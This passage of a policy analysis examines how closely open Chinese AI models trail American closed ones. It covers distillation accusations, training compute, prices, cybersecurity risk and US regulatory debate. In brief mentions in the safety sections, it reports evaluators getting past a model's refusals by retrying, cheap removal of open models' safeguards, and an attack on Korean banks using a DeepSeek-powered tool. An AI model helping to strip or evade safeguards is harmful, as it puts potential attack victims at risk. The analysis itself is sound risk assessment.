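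The US government has gone further than either company. The NSA, CISA and FBI name six developers that they say took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, had made that accusation in July, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

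None of the three accused companies had responded to Anthropic's February claims when TechInformed covered them, and DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, according to The News. China's Commerce Ministry said the American officials' charges had no basis in fact or law, as reported in Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

### How much distillation explains

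The campaigns may well have happened as described and still made only a modest difference. Anthropic counted exchanges and the agencies counted tokens, but neither measured how much worse Kimi K3 would have been without the campaigns. That would require training the same model with and without the American data, which only Moonshot could do.

The amount of data doesn't show how much distillation helped these models. A few billion tokens is tiny compared with the 18 trillion Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5-72B in 2024, so distillation can't have supplied their general knowledge. But just 800,000 examples from DeepSeek changed the small models a lot. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are about four times that number, and DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than a fifth of it.

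The amount of distillation also does not predict which company does best. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges in Anthropic's February figures, but Moonshot and Z.ai built the open models that matched Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Z.ai was not among the three companies in those figures, although the agencies say it had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

Timing also weakens the claim about Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, when developers teach a finished base model how to behave and work through tasks, but not in the long and expensive stage before that. In Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and some credited K3's technical innovations.

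Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it supports limits on chip exports to China. It argues that Chinese developers' rapid progress makes those limits look ineffective unless people know how much of it comes from American models. Its figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic has described the kinds of evidence it used without publishing the records.

Hacking ability is a better test than any of these arguments. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and the public Fable 5 doesn't answer cybersecurity requests itself. Moonshot therefore had little chance to copy Mythos's hacking skills directly, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Some of that skill may have come from Fable's answers to ordinary programming questions, since being good at programming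 helps with hacking, but Moonshot must have developed much of it itself.

tilmanr and Schaeffer still think distillation deserves particular attention, partly because American companies can do something about it. That is a sensible reason, and it doesn't require distillation to be the main cause. The evidence best fits a middle position: distillation saves open developers time and money, especially on agents' skills, but a company that couldn't train a strong model by itself would not get near the frontier with it.

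### How far training compute limits them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, which gives 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI gives the same figure. It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as much, but calls that number speculative.

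The table pairs three closed models with open ones that came within two points of them on Epoch AI's capability index.

| Closed model | Operations | Open model | Operations | Ratio | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 8 | 3.1 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 119 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 5.7 |

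Grok 4 is an extreme case because its developer, xAI, used a very large amount of compute for the score the model got. The other two ratios are still large. Developers of all kinds learn to train more efficiently over time, and a common estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, an elevenfold reduction should take about 28 months, but Moonshot achieved it in less than six. The GPT-5 estimate could be too high, or efficiency may now be improving faster. Otherwise, reproducing an advance must take much less compute than making it first.

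These figures cover only the training of the finished model. A leading developer also pays for failed experiments, many of which a follower can skip because it knows which direction worked. If the follower also trains on a stronger model's answers, it benefits from compute that another developer paid for.

Chips nevertheless limit Chinese developers. Lambert told Huxiu that most of them train on Nvidia processors because Huawei's can run a finished model but can't yet handle large-scale training. With far less compute than the American leaders, they have less room to try new designs. This matters little while they can copy others' advances, but it would seriously hinder a developer trying to take the lead. Their limited compute is also consistent with Epoch AI's figures, which show that the compute behind the best open models rose only from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations between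 May 2025 and January 2026. Most of the improvement in those models therefore came from better methods and data. Moonshot probably used considerably more compute for Kimi K3, which has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.5, but the parameter count alone doesn't determine the compute because the model uses only some of its parameters at a time.

Anthropic argues that chip limits restrict distillation too. They do restrict training the base model and reinforcement learning, but they hardly restrict training on a closed model's answers. Training K2.5 on ten billion tokens of Claude's answers would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.03% of the computation Moonshot used for the whole model.

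### What could change the lag

Closed developers are trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic is developing safeguards to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models, and the three agencies recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing it.

Blocking access may already be having some effect. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Moonshot has begun distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is also running late. But GLM-5.5 could be late for other reasons, and Moonshot still has other companies' models to distill. If Moonshot's next model falls much further behind than K3.1 Pro did, that would be better evidence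 that access matters.

The chip shortage could have a larger effect. Lambert expected that over the following 12 months, the accepted estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models would grow to between six months and a year. He thought Huawei would need several years to catch up with Nvidia in training chips. But the shortage would help Chinese developers in the long run if it pushed Huawei to improve faster.

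AI could also speed up research at the leading companies, which have the best models and the most compute to run them. In September, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI discussed the published evidence for this with Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Denain was most struck by OpenAI's report that its researchers' spending on Codex was doubling every month. But some of that growth may have come from researchers who had previously used ChatGPT for the same work, and Denain did not think the published figures were strong evidence that AI would soon accelerate its own development without human help. By 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer were citing newer assessments that pointed to faster progress than expected.

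If open developers always need four months to copy an advance, faster research by the leaders would widen the score gap but leave the lag at four months. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month lag equals 4.7 points, and at twice that pace it would equal 9.3. For the lag itself to grow, AI would have to help the leaders more than their followers, which could easily happen if the leaders keep their best models to themselves. Public models help both sides, and MiniMax was already using Claude Code for its own software development, according to the agencies.

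A deliberate slowdown by American companies would narrow the gap. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that its effect depends on how much of the Chinese developers' ability is their own and how much comes from American models. A company that mostly copies would catch up within months and then have nothing left to copy. One with enough chips, data and ideas of its own would keep improving and take the lead.

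## What a short lag means for prices and for safety

The fear that AI models will become a commodity depends on three claims. Open models are good enough for most of the work customers pay for. They cost less, because any company with the hardware can host the same weights, and competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of running them. Customers can switch easily. If all three are true, closed developers have to cut their prices to keep customers, and may not earn enough to train the next model.

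A short lag strengthens the argument because an open model soon matches the closed one. Suppose a closed model costs $1 billion to train and its developer can charge extra for it only until an open model catches up. If that takes 19.7 months, as in SemiAnalysis's early scaling era, the extra income has to average $51 million a month to cover the training. If catching up takes 4.8 months, the extra income has to average $208 million a month.

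A company of Anthropic's size may still be able to afford that. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues put its annual recurring revenue, a year's income at the current rate of sales, at more than $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month. Their argument that closed developers needn't despair is behind the paywall, but public figures on prices and usage allow a partial test of the three claims.

### What a finished task costs

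According to Mozilla, the best open model on 1 September was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, at 60% of the leader's list price. It was two points behind Claude Fable 5, at 30% of Fable's price. The closed leader therefore scored one point more than Fable 5 at about half the price. Closed developers also undercut one another, so their prices would be under some pressure even without open models.

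List prices are a poor guide to what a task costs, because models need different numbers of tokens to finish it. AISI compared cost per task in its cybersecurity tests. It paired models that had done about equally well on its short tasks and counted only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Cost per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
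| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | 45 |

DeepSeek's ratio is so large partly because it charges very little for repeated text. An agent resends its whole history to the model at every step, and developers charge less for text that their servers have recently processed and stored, or "cached". At the prices CAISI used in its spring evaluation, V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new text and 1.45 cents per million of cached text, a discount of more than 99%.

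On 16 August, after AISI's July comparison, DeepSeek raised its prices for text its models write by 2.3 to 4.6 times. Mozilla says this was the first increase in an open model's list price. Even if DeepSeek had raised every price by 4.6 times, V4 Pro would cost $1.29 per task, about a tenth as much as Opus 4.5.

Small closed models are much closer competitors. CAISI looked for an American model that was neither significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

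The two companies' token prices help explain the range. V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for reading new text, a fifth as much for reading cached text and 23% less for writing. At those prices, summarising a 100,000-token file in 2,000 tokens would cost 18 cents with V4 Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. But an agent that reads 50,000 new tokens and two million cached ones, then writes 30,000, would cost 22 cents with V4 Pro and 32 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. So open models are not always the cheapest way to get a given level of ability.

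AISI and CAISI both left out tasks that either model failed, but failures can have costs beyond tokens. Suppose each failure takes $100 of an employee's time to repair. GLM-5.2 saves $9.05 per task compared with Opus 4.6, so Opus is cheaper overall if it fails at least ten fewer tasks in every hundred. If a failure costs only $10, Opus would have to fail about 90 fewer tasks in every hundred to justify its price.

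### Who uses open models and who earns the money

Some buyers have switched to open models with little trouble. Flo Crivello, who runs the San Francisco AI assistant startup Lindy.ai, told NPR in July that Anthropic had been the company's largest expense. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill* (Li, 2026, in *Beijing Review*) reports that Lindy.ai had been paying Anthropic more than the combined salaries of over two dozen employees. Moving to DeepSeek V4 cut the cost of running models to a tenth. *Beijing Review* is a Chinese state magazine with an obvious interest in such stories, but the account comes from Crivello.

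Large companies use Chinese open models too. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer-service interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so an open model can take business from developers of closed models without earning its own developer anything.

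Usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one account, also seem to support the commodity argument. Mozilla found that in August, eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models by token volume were open, and DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests after Google had led for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually likely to switch models, since the service exists to make switching easy, and its figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

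Open models also bring in less money than their token counts suggest. AISI's cost estimate for a long run with GLM-5.2 works out to 46 cents per million tokens. If Fireworks earned that much on each of its 40 trillion tokens a day, it would take in about $6.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's revenue. Many of its customers probably use cheaper models, which would make the actual figure lower.

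Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence against the argument. Cloutier and colleagues report that the company added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue after the general release of Claude Code in May 2025, a period that includes open models' fastest catch-up. However, revenue can grow while profit margins shrink. The figure also dates from less than four weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so it is too early to reflect K3's effect on Anthropic's sales.

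#### Why customers don't simply switch

In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, where production means use in a finished product or service. The obstacles respondents named included infrastructure or computing costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), and the difficulty of deploying and hosting a model (23%). Only 17% said performance was not good enough. Mozilla promotes open AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate these obstacles.

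The survey suggests that ease of switching is the weakest of the three claims. Renting an open model from a host removes some of the difficulties, but closed developers also sell things that don't come with a model's weights. Mozilla lists security certification, compliance with American health-privacy rules and a promise not to retain customers' data. SemiAnalysis's staff prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 partly because of products such as Claude Code.

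In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Lambert (2026) describes open models as a complement to strong closed ones. On this view, companies will use open models to build agents customised for their own work, but will still need closed models because open ones will always be behind in performance. Airbnb's support assistant is one such agent, and many developers use both kinds of model, which fits Lambert's description.

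But models that complement each other in a company's software can still compete for its budget. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on a closed model, then moves the easiest 80% of the work to an open model at a tenth of the price. It now pays the closed developer $20,000 a month and the open model's host $8,000. The work left with the closed developer would have to grow fivefold to make up for the lost income. Anthropic's growth suggests that demand has so far grown faster than customers have moved work away.

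Open models may also lose some of their price advantage. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised computing, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer can't take back a permissive licence for weights that others already host, so old models should stay cheap. But it can put stricter terms on its next model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

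### The lag as time to prepare

AISI describes the lag as a window in which network defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. For example, they can use a closed model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have an equally good model.

A developer that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it loses these powers over every copy that somebody else runs. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can often reverse that training. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but AISI got around the refusals by retrying a few times. The House committees say removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Özcan and colleagues add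 that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further.

Not every defender gets the full lag to prepare. For much of the seven months between Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro, only Anthropic and selected partners could use a model with Mythos's hacking skills. A hospital that wasn't a partner had to rely on the partners to find the flaws in its software, suppliers to fix them, and its own staff to install the fixes.

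The House committees argue that the window is already shorter in cybersecurity, where they say it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Epoch AI's longer estimate for GLM-5.3 covers a wider range of cyber skills. The two findings may both be right, because open models can catch up on one skill sooner than they do on average, and defenders have to prepare for whichever dangerous skill arrives first.

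Low prices also let attackers make more attempts, so a comparison of single attempts understates what an attacker with a cheap model can do. At the prices AISI used in July, one long run with Opus 4.5 cost about $85, enough for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each attempt at an attack independently had a 5% chance of working, at least one of 71 attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Extra attempts don't help with a step that the model can never complete, and in a well-defended network they would set off alarms, which AISI's exercises lacked.

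The lag also doesn't measure how much damage a model can do today. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging the risk by both what Chinese systems can do and how far behind they are. For example, in late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek's model had been weaker than both the best open model and the best closed one. The case doesn't show that the attacker needed downloadable weights, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models online.

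### The case for open weights

An open model's permanence makes it risky but is also one of its attractions. AISI notes that a provider can't change or retire a model that a customer has downloaded. A company can run it on private machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task and pay only for the computing. Researchers can study the weights directly, and some of AISI's safety research depends on this.

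Open models also reach people whom commercial developers have little reason to serve. Mozilla mentions a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who use a phone with no signal to diagnose cassava plants from a photo of a leaf. But a model that fits on a phone poses little danger of advanced hacking, so a restriction on the most capable open models could leave most of these uses unaffected.

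Özcan and colleagues propose rules like these, which would require developers to show that a more capable model is safe before releasing it openly. They point out that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others, so it makes little sense to treat "open models" as a single category. But size is an imperfect guide to danger, and a rule based on tests would need an agreed standard, which did not exist when they wrote.

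Defenders of open models reply that critics compare them with an idealised closed model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure. An essay on Lambert's list by Florian Brand, who helped SemiAnalysis choose its models, describes how users regularly bypass closed models' safeguards and cause real harm. This is a fair objection to treating closed models as safe, but only the developer of a closed model can fix a bypass for every user at once.

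The right comparison is between what attackers can do with open models and what they could do without them. Lambert also lists a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which found that open language models added very little to the known risks. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it is weak evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which completed an entire simulated attack in AISI's tests.

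### The American debate over Chinese models

The Trump administration had considered restricting Chinese open models before Kimi K3 appeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several proposals, including putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all the proposals. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

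Kimi K3 revived the idea in July. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries spent weeks debating how far to intervene. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models.

Much of Silicon Valley objected. Li reports that an association representing 179 founders and companies asked the White House to preserve access to open models, including foreign ones. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. According to the *New York Times* report summarised by The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions, even though OpenAI had signed an industry letter on open models. The administration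 backed off for the time being.

In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats criticised the administration's AI policy as unpredictable.

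The government took narrower action instead. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built with them. The order doesn't ban private use, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order dates from late July, but the department made it public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that in September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

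Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation, although the NSA, CISA and FBI had accused six developers of it the month before. A listing might have done less than its supporters hoped, since Zhipu was already on the list and anyone could still download its models.

The House committees pressed for more on 20 November. They compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argued that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

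*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, recording which AI components a product contains, and building an American open-weight alternative. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) presents the American alternative as a way to spare Americans from choosing between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. These were recommendations, and private companies remained free to use Chinese models.

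#### What restrictions could achieve

A ban on commercial use of Chinese models could protect American companies from hidden flaws in those models and from depending on a supplier that might later change its terms. It would do little about misuse, because criminals would ignore it and copies of the weights would remain available abroad. It would also remove much of the competition that limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, since the best American open model is much further behind them than the best Chinese one.

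Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models, American and Chinese, for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks, and barring those that fail from the American market. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would combine testing with restrictions on Chinese models. Testing is more useful than a ban if it happens before release, when a developer can still hold back the weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. If a model failed a test after release, it could be kept out of American products, but attackers could still use it.

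Building American alternatives would reduce dependence on China. But if Amazon discovered a dangerous ability in its open model Ergo, it could not recall the copies, just as Moonshot could not recall copies of Kimi K3.
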